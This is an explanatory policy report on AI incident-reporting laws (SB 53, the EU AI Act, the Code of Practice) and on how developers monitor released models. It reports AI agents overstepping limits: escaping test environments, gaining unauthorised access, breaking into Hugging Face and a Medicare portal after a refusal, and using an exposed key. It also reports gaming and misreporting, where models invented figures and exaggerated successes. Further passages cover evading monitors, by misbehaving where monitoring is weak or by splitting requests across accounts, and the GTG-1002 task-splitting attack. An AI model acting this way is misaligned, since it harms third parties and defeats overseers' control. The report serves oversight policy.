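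The weeks before the Hugging Face breach make a good case for reporting near misses. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Between 12 May and 5 July, OpenAI's agents communicated without permission, reached the internet, gained administrator access to an internal service and crashed it. OpenAI has not said that any of this harmed an outsider. If companies had to report only incidents that caused harm, OpenAI would not have had to report anything until its agents were inside another company's servers.

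Near misses are also more common than disasters, so regulators can learn from them sooner. If one escape in 200 did serious damage, an authority that heard only about serious damage would miss, on average, 199 of every 200 escapes, even though those might have had the same cause. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

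But a reporting duty might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. A company that does not recognise an event as a near miss will not report it. The duty would have helped only if it had made someone at OpenAI write down the May events, decide how serious they were and pass that assessment to the security team. Nobody can know whether it would have done so, but it seems plausible because companies take legal deadlines seriously.

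The main objection to making every blocked attempt reportable is that officials could receive thousands of reports a day and miss the important one. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, and the number of minor attempts must be far higher. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, and its review found that agents had probed the limits of their environment more and more often during one training run. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty inside companies, where staff must check and sort large numbers of automated alerts.

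The near misses that reached officials would also be a biased sample. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. People outside the company don't complain about harm that didn't happen, so the developer's own monitoring would have to find almost all the near misses. The companies that monitored most closely would then appear to have the most dangerous models. A developer might also train its models in a way that taught them to misbehave only where monitoring was weak, and it would then report fewer near misses while its models became more dangerous.

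The other objection is vagueness. A model that considers an escape in its written reasoning and decides against it has arguably come close to escaping, and so has one that types a forbidden command into a program that cannot run it. Lawmakers have struggled to define even reportable cyber incidents, which should be easier because they are more familiar. In comments on a proposal for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still lacked a settled definition of a reportable one four years later. The institute had the same worry about the phrase "critical safety incident".

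Both objections are weaker against a narrow rule than a broad one. A law could require an immediate report when a model enters a system or network that its developer had not authorised it to use, whether or not any harm follows. Investigators can check this against computer logs without guessing how close the model came to causing harm. The rule would have covered the internet access of 26 May. It would also cover Anthropic's breaches if the law defined authorised systems as those the developer meant the model to reach, rather than those the faulty test allowed it to reach. It would leave out blocked attempts, which developers could log and summarise for the regulator at intervals.

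METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, is similar. Companies would systematically log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. This would still leave out some important near misses. A blocked attempt by a very capable model may be more alarming than a successful one by a weak model, but a rule based on crossing a boundary would treat the successful one as more serious. The deception trigger in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act could cover some of those cases, which is a reason to keep it.

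### One incident or many

Even a clear definition of an incident doesn't settle how to count incidents. The July breach was one incident if counted by its cause, at least five if counted by the outside services the agents entered (Hugging Face and four others where they used exposed credentials), and about 700 if counted by the agents that took part in the attack. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, and ask in particular how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or many separate deployments.

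What counts as one incident can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a frontier model, acting without human oversight, defrauds 3 million people of $400 each. The total loss of $1.2 billion is above the catastrophic threshold in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. But both require the damage to arise from "a single incident", and neither defines the term. If each fraud is a separate incident, the largest loss is $400, and the developer has nothing to report under that trigger. If the frauds count as one incident because they share a cause, the total loss exceeds the threshold and the developer must report it.

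The OECD's definition deals with this better because it includes a "series of events". The AI Act's wording also gives some support for adding up the losses, since it refers to a malfunction that leads to serious harm, and one malfunction can lead to many losses. In the case of the 5,000 frauds, the flaw in the model would be the malfunction and the $2 million in losses would be the harm.

Grouping failures by cause suits a developer, which has one fault to repair, but it suits victims and deployers less well. A bank that lost money in March and an employer that rejected good applicants in June may have been harmed by the same flaw, but they need different remedies and answer to different regulators. Grouping can also hide how widespread a problem is. A developer that reported a flaw once, after ten complaints, could say it had no duty to report again when complaints reached 10,000. Yet if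 developers had to file a separate report for every failure, popular models would look worse than unpopular ones simply because more people use them.

A workable rule would require the developer to file one report for each cause and update it with the number of failures, people affected and products involved. The law's severity test would then apply to the total. The same failure recurring after the developer had announced a repair would count as a new incident, because the regulator needs to know that the repair didn't work. To track trends, officials could divide the number of failures by some measure of use, as transport agencies do with deaths per mile travelled.

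This rule depends on somebody recognising that separate failures have the same cause, which may not be clear until an investigation is well under way. Failures in unrelated products may share a cause, even though two deaths linked to chatbots may have little in common beyond appearances. Each of the 5,000 fraud victims knows about one loss, and their banks may know about a few dozen. The developer could connect the losses only if someone told it about them.

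## Reporting an incident: deadlines, contents and incentives

The law must specify whom a developer has to tell after discovering an incident, and how quickly. A break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how a report can arrive late even when the company went looking for the problem. The case is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of its own emails and text messages about it on 23 November.

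### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The test questions included some about public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The agent did see aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

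Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of test and training runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

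OpenAI said it spent the weeks between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

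### Who must report, and how soon

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers of any size 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in 2027, have the same 24-hour rule but set the ordinary deadline at 72 hours.

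The EU AI Act contains two separate incident-reporting duties. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does for companies that sign it. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as a tool that screens job applicants, and sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. The Code uses the same three deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

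| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| All three, if life is in imminent danger | The same developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
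| Code of Practice | Signatories | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities; for some providers, the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |

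The Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a stolen model. One justification for the difference is that a quick warning can still limit the damage from a theft or a power cut, while it may take time to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

### The deadlines applied to the Medicare breach

The American deadlines did not apply to OpenAI in this case. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. EU law probably did not apply either, because the breach did little damage and happened on an Australian server. The table shows what each rule would have required if it had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

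| Rule | Latest date for the report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | 58 |
| Code of Practice, 5 days | 17 August | 60 |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 70 |
| Article 55, "without undue delay" | No fixed date | Not fixed |
| OpenAI's actual email | 10 September | 84 |

The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because nobody was in danger. The Code's two-day deadline would not have applied either, because the agent disrupted nothing and officials took the portal offline themselves. OpenAI could have disputed the five-day deadline, which is only for serious breaches, because Services Australia rated the impact as low. If the incident had instead counted as serious harm to property, the Code would have allowed 15 days, as California does.

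Schwab and colleagues argue that a company can never breach a reporting duty that has no stated deadline. This is slightly overstated, because a regulator could still call a 29-day delay undue. But OpenAI would reply that it was checking the facts, and a court would have to decide how much checking was reasonable. A 72-hour deadline avoids most of this dispute.

Even the 72-hour rule would have cut only 26 of the 84 days, because 55 had passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies detect incidents sooner, and it gives them a reason not to look. OpenAI discovered the breach by searching old records, and a competitor that never searched would have had no deadline to meet. Lawmakers could instead count from when a company *should* have discovered the incident, or require companies to search their agents' records at fixed intervals. A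 monthly search might have found the Medicare breach in July. OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to the Straits Times.

The date of discovery is also open to argument. An automated log may record a break-in weeks before an analyst reads the entry, and lawyers may take even longer to agree that the break-in meets the legal definition. SB 53 requires the report to state the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Unless the Office of Emergency Services asks for the discovery date on its form, officials will not be able to tell from the report whether it was on time.

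Faster reports would also have gone to officials in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels rather than to Services Australia, which needed a direct warning, marked urgent and addressed to someone on duty. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the organisation whose server its model entered. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates.

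### From the first report to the root cause

California requires very little in a first report. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can write this before it understands the cause. If it learns more later, it may file an amended report but does not have to, and the reporting provision never requires it to explain why the incident happened.

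The Code of Practice requires much more. According to METR's summary, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must set out the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns found in post-market monitoring, and the corrective measures the signatory has taken or recommends. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years.

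If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach under the Code on 17 August, its first update would have been due by 14 September, a day before the Australians confirmed the flaw. If taking the portal offline on 15 September resolved the incident, the final report would have been due by 14 November. But taking the portal offline protected only one website, and OpenAI still had to stop its models from doing the same thing elsewhere. If resolution includes that work, OpenAI would have had to keep sending updates until it was done.

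The root cause likewise depends on how far back an investigator looks. The portal had a flaw, which Services Australia could fix. The agent exploited the flaw because it treated a refusal as something to get around. It was able to do this because OpenAI had given it internet access without the usual safeguards. OpenAI then took eight weeks to find the record of what had happened.

OpenAI's email said that its model had broken into a government server but presented the matter as a vulnerability, and the agency's security team handled it as one. The team's "low" rating was reasonable for the data involved, but it did not reflect the more important fact that an AI agent had broken in without anyone asking it to. A report form for AI incidents should therefore have separate questions about the damage and the model's behaviour.

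### Who may read the report

California keeps individual incident reports confidential by exempting them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The statute has no provision on sharing reports with foreign governments or other developers.

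Instead, the Office of Emergency Services will write a yearly summary. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027. It will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, with the details anonymised and aggregated. Because so few companies train frontier models, a summary detailed enough to be useful might also reveal which companies had the incidents, but a count alone would tell readers little.

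A yearly summary is also too slow for a developer whose own model may have the same fault, because an incident reviewed in January could take almost a year to appear. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a trick for bypassing one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models. They call for a system that sends warnings to everyone who may need to act, including businesses that build products on a model.

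Cybersecurity researchers usually first report a flaw to whoever can fix it, and publish the details later. That order would have suited the Medicare case, because an announcement before 15 September could have shown other attackers how to get into the portal. Once the portal was offline, there was less reason to withhold the details.

But officials can have their own reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September a ministerial staffer noticed that OpenAI had just promised to publish incidents more quickly, and asked whether it would publish this one. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". The prime minister announced the breach the following week. An organisation should have time to repair its systems after a break-in, but the law should limit how long it can delay publication. Many security researchers use a limit of 90 days.

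### Why companies hold back

A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits, inspections and bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. The fine for not reporting may be too small to outweigh these risks. METR puts the maximum under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. If a company thinks officials have a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident, its expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000. If reporting would lose the company $5 million in business, hiding the incident would be cheaper even if discovery were certain.

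This calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when a concealed incident comes to light, which can far exceed the fine. It also assumes that silence is deliberate, when often the staff disagree about whether an event counts as an incident, or the lawyers want to settle the facts before anyone writes them down. Lawmakers can make early reports less risky by treating them as provisional and not punishing honest mistakes that the company later corrects.

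OpenAI has tried to show that companies can set their own deadlines. On 16 September it disclosed six incidents and published a new process for reporting others (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines as six business days for cases ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations.

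The new deadlines would be a large improvement if OpenAI kept to them. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered several of the six incidents on 25 May, 114 days before it published them. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission while looking up a Californian county's earnings figures. When it couldn't get the figures, it made some up. OpenAI still decides whether an event qualifies and how much investigation it needs. The loosest deadline also covers cases like the Medicare breach, although OpenAI could warn the victim privately while it investigates.

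OpenAI says the industry has no common standard for disclosing such behaviour and that it hopes others will adopt similar rules, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The newspaper says Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late.

### What aviation and cybersecurity offer

American aviation makes it safer for people to admit mistakes. Pilots and others can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, but NASA cannot, so pilots can report an error without confessing to the agency that could punish them. Bommasani and colleagues note that aviation reporting also offers limited immunity from enforcement. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations or crimes.

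AI law could copy the practice of separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes. California does this only partly, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but the attorney general, who can sue developers, may see them too. India's proposals go further. Its 2025 governance guidelines describe a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and a separate committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach". Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately left out penalties.

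Aviation's immunity for people who report incidents would be harder to copy. It protects pilots, who number in the many thousands and may fear losing their licences, whereas frontier developers are a few very large companies. Immunity could let a developer escape the consequences of serious carelessness by reporting it. Regulators can also compare airlines' reports with accidents that everyone can see, but an agent's break-in may leave no trace outside the developer's logs and an unmonitored server. It would make more sense to protect individual employees, and companies that promptly report events in which nobody was hurt, while keeping penalties for harm and concealment.

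The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies to report a significant attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The 72 hours start once the company *reasonably believes* that an attack has occurred. This wording would suit AI incidents well because a company cannot wait until it has confirmed every detail. The Act also limits the use of these reports in lawsuits and enforcement, but it still lacks a settled definition of a reportable attack.

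The cyber law requires the victim of an attack to report it, which works when the victim is the first to know. In the Medicare case, the victim did not know about the incident until the company responsible wrote to it. An AI law therefore has to require the developer whose model did the damage to report it, and that developer has more to lose by reporting than a hacked company does.

A developer reporting the same incident to three states and the EU would have to fill in several forms with different deadlines. Bommasani and colleagues warn that scattered reporting systems cause "reporting fatigue". SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. Developers could then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rule, and breaking it would also violate California law.

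### Reports from users, deployers and employees

Some failures are visible only to the people they affect. Sidhu and colleagues observe that developers and deployers may both miss harms spread thinly across many people, and that the first sign may be a bug report, a police report or a news story. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and encourages them with a public leaderboard of contributors.

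Official channels give outsiders a smaller role. California must let the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and may ignore those from the public. The public can report only the four kinds of event listed in SB 53, and few outsiders would learn of one. A nurse who saw a model repeatedly suggest the wrong dose, for example, would have no reason to write to this office.

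The Code of Practice handles this better by requiring signatories to tell deployers and users how to report incidents to them. Deployers matter most because they can supply the model version, the instructions they gave the model and a record of its answers, which an individual user usually cannot. With those details from several customers, a developer could check whether separate complaints have the same cause. Officials would still need their own way to receive complaints that a developer ignores.

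Employees know about incidents that no outsider can see. As METR explains, SB 53 protects two kinds of disclosure by staff based in California:

- Employees responsible for assessing or managing risk may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with authority over such risks.
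- Any employee may report a suspected violation of SB 53, or of any other state or federal statute, to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate.

The first protection would have done little for an OpenAI employee who worried in August that Australia had not been told, because a break-in at a statistics portal falls well short of a catastrophe. The second might have covered a report to an American agency if the employee reasonably believed that the break-in was a federal crime. Neither protection lists a foreign government or the press as a permitted recipient. Illinois's protection is broader because it covers good-faith disclosure of a violation of SB 315 without specifying who may receive it, and METR thinks this may include the press.

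In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that many older whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. SB 53 partly closes this gap for large developers by requiring them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether protection should extend to contractors, who do much of the testing at some companies. SB 53's protections, as METR describes them, are for employees.

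In Europe, signatories of the Code promise to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year, and the AI Office runs an online tool for reports. EU law protects people from retaliation if it governs their employment contracts. An engineer in San Francisco would usually have to rely on American law, even when reporting a breach of the EU's rules.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Outside the EU and a few American states, a developer may have no legal duty to report. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, as of July 2026. Of their 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and 78 are confirmed absences, meaning that the researchers looked for a rule and established that there was none. One jurisdiction can account for several records. Ten of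 the twenty have no reporting duty of their own, although the EU's duty applies in two of those, France and Germany.

According to the study, an enforceable reporting duty must specify who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody files it. Only three of the 27 provisions specify both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Nineteen specify no consequence. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding rule in force that requires an AI provider to report a serious incident.

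Australia had 45 provisions across the four areas of AI governance that the study covered, but only two were on incident reporting, and the one that applied to providers was non-binding guidance. Ministers could call OpenAI's delay unacceptable, but they could not say it had missed a deadline set by an AI law. The government has since asked a taskforce to consider whether existing law is adequate, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

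Other laws can fill some of the gap. India routes some AI incidents through its cyber agency, which requires a report within six hours, and South Korea asks financial firms to tell their existing supervisor. These channels already have staff and, often, legal powers. But Schwab and colleagues warn that each channel keeps its original conditions for reporting, so an AI incident that exposes no personal data and interrupts no service may not have to be reported to anyone. The Medicare breach exposed no personal data and interrupted no service.

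Even where reports are compulsory, each company reports only on its own models or services. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in the twenty jurisdictions that creates a body to combine reports from different developers and look for shared faults. If the same fault appeared in models from three companies, a regulator might receive three separate reports, and nobody would be responsible for comparing them. European financial regulation already requires firms to group their own incidents to find common causes.

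## Monitoring what a released model is used for

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and most of what happens to a released model happens in other people's accounts and products. Monitoring is how the developer finds out. Part of the work is a search for abusers, such as a gang that uses a model to write malware. The rest is a count of ordinary use, such as how many hospitals rely on a model and for which tasks. Developers have their own reasons to look for abusers, but regulators seldom get the count. (Watching the agents that a developer runs itself, like those that attacked Hugging Face, is a separate problem.)

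### What a developer can see through each channel

How much a developer sees depends mainly on how the user reaches the model. The table describes typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Channel | What the developer can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chat product | Whole conversations, uploaded files, payment details, the account's history | What the user does with the answer |
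| Its API | Requests and answers, the customer's account, volume and timing | Who the customer's own users are |
| Cloud resale | Whatever the cloud company passes on, often only totals | The text of requests |
| Zero data retention | Each request while the model is processing it | Any text from the past |
| Open weights | Download counts, public discussion | Almost all use |

Developers can see the most about how a model is used in their own chat products, where they can compare today's conversation with what the same person asked last month. Through the API, a single account may carry requests from a million people using a customer's app. Some developers therefore let business customers attach a coded user ID to each request, so that the developer can block one abusive user without learning the person's name or cutting off the whole app.

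When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the cloud company often does the monitoring instead of the developer. This can work well, but if a criminal buys from two cloud companies and directly from the developer, each of the three sees only a small customer.

Zero data retention is a contract term that requires the developer to delete the text of each request and answer once it has delivered the answer. Hospitals, banks and law firms ask for it because they handle other people's confidential information. The developer can still screen each request as it arrives, but cannot review the text later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records of its own test runs. If a customer with zero data retention had caused a similar breach, the developer would have had no such records to search.

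### From a flagged request to a closed account

Developers monitor in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, because checking everything thoroughly would be too slow and expensive. They might look for, say, a request for help writing software that steals passwords.

A real-time classifier, a small model that takes little compute to run, first scores the request for signs of forbidden use. Another classifier scores the answer before the user sees it. Each score has to be ready in a fraction of a second, so these classifiers work best on material that is easy to recognise. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, where software can compare an uploaded image with a database of known ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such material (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from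 a classifier trained to recognise new images.

If a request looks suspicious but not plainly forbidden, the developer can let it through and have a larger model review the whole conversation, perhaps minutes later. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but the user already has the answer by then.

The developer then periodically analyzes stored logs, comparing activity across accounts and weeks to find patterns that no single conversation contains, such as fifty new accounts sending nearly identical instructions. It can also search old logs for a trick it has only recently learned about.

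Human investigators take over when the pattern looks serious. They link accounts through payment cards, network addresses or reused text, and try to work out who is behind them. At this point employees may read what people wrote, which is the system's main intrusion on privacy. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deleting or disguising user data protects privacy but makes an incident harder to trace. Disguising it can also fail, since researchers have recovered personal details from data that organisations thought they had anonymised. A sensible compromise is to let software scan conversations broadly but limit which ones employees can open, and to record a reason each time they open one.

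Finally, the developer acts against the account with a warning, suspension or ban, and it may also tell victims or the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The 2026 figure includes accounts that broke the terms of service or came from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic does not break the figure down by reason, so it does not show how many accounts were banned for criminal use.

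Some of the bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed, up from about 3% a year earlier. These percentages don't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because a fraudster with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal and an innocent user may switch to a competitor instead.

Outsiders know little about how well each layer works. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six clearly described output monitoring, and five were vague about it. Only Microsoft and Nvidia described any way of tracing what happens downstream. The comparison covers only what companies wrote in their frameworks, which can differ from what they do. For instance, the researchers found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, although Anthropic publishes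 long accounts of the users it has caught.

### Ten malicious conversations in ten million

Monitoring needs layers because serious misuse is rare. In an invented example, used because developers seldom publish real numbers, a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, 10 of them malicious. Its first classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second review keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

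| Stage | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| After the first classifier | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| After the second review | About 8.6 | About 100 |

More than 99.9% of the first classifier's alarms are false, even though the classifier seems excellent. At ten minutes per alarm, the company would need more than 200 people working full time to read a day's alarms. After the second review, about one alarm in thirteen is real, and two or three people could read all the remaining alarms, but one or two malicious conversations a day go undetected.

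If the first classifier were made more sensitive, so that it caught 99% of malicious conversations but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would find only 0.4 more malicious conversations and raise 90,000 more false alarms each day.

The example also assumes that a conversation is either malicious or harmless, and that the text shows which. In cybersecurity the text often doesn't, because a professional tester and an attacker may use identical words to ask a model to scan a network for weak points.

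Looking at accounts instead of conversations partly overcomes this difficulty. Suppose a weak classifier flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, and the developer investigates any account with at least five flags. An attacker who sends 200 requests has about a 97% chance of reaching five flags, while an ordinary user who sends 200 has a chance of about two in a million. In practice the ordinary user's chance is higher, because some legitimate users, such as people who teach computer security, will set off the classifier repeatedly. The calculation still shows why an account's history is so valuable for detecting misuse and why zero data retention is such a serious loss to the developer.

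The attacker can evade the system by spreading the 200 requests over 100 accounts. Each account then sends two requests, so none can collect five flags.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its models to break into other organisations' computers (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

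The attackers used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They had also built a program that kept the overall plan and handed out small tasks, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked like routine technical work, and the copies of Claude doing the tasks did not have the overall plan. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

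A classifier that judged one request at a time would have had little evidence of the operation. Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human could type. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning some of the targets. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

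So the later layers of the pipeline worked, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic gives no date for the start of the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran unnoticed. The account also names no victims, and the company had an interest both in showing its vigilance and in stressing what its models can do. It did report one detail that makes its model look less capable. Claude often exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

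### What the misuse reports add

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of misuse for several years. OpenAI began in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation, North Koreans who obtained jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware. The companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports show what kinds of misuse occur but not how common each kind is.

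Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is the closest thing to a count. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The company's own scoring system rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. The increase could mean that attackers are becoming more dangerous or that Anthropic is getting better at catching dangerous ones. The sample also includes only accounts on which investigators had enough detail.

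In the study, neither the product an attacker used (the chat product, the API or Claude Code) nor the number of different techniques predicted the risk. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 had the maximum overall score, but the 30 techniques it used were comparable to the number used by many medium-risk attackers. The most dangerous attackers stood out because they built software around the model to link the stages of an attack. A developer is more likely to notice such software in a long record of an account's activity than in any one request.

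Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its hardest cases involve users who hid behind other people's accounts. One operation ran a family of fake dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude playing a person. These profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The model's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the purpose was to make lonely people pay for more messages. In another case, criminals used an API key stolen from a legitimate company for about three weeks, so their requests would have appeared to the developer to come from a paying customer.

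Resellers make the problem larger. In the same report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and kept at least some of the answers to train its models. Anthropic is accusing a competitor, and its evidence is its own logs. If the accusations are true, the customers did not know which company's model they were using, and Anthropic could not tell from the accounts who those customers were.

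The case also shows how much sensitive information investigators can end up reading. Anthropic's staff found live passwords that an engineer at a Chinese state company had pasted in, and surveillance data about a person whom someone was tracking through hundreds of cameras. Neither the engineer nor the person under surveillance had agreed to anything with Anthropic. Privacy terms between a developer and its customers do not protect them, so rules on who may read logs and what may be published from them need to cover third parties too.

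No developer sees a whole operation, because abusers seldom stick to one platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they sometimes also use different AI models for different parts of a job. They also go where monitoring is weakest. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's best-protected model and switched to an older Claude model and an American rival's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The companies now share warnings voluntarily.

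The text that users exchange with a model often reveals an operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which discussed how they avoided exposure. Investigators who could see only billing totals, as is the case under many cloud contracts, would have missed it.

### Failures that monitors miss

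Released models can also fail without being misused. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on how companies detect these ordinary failures. It uses hundreds of thousands of incident records from Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and the same number from its other cloud services. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, but only 13.7% of incidents in the other services. The monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%).

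These incidents mainly involved slow or failed services rather than abuse or dangerous answers. Of the serious cases that the researchers classified by hand, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% a failed deployment, and 14.5% bad output from the model. Users were often the first to notice the bad output. A monitor can easily check whether more than 4% of calls to a service have failed in the past hour, but checking whether an answer about a drug dose is right is harder.

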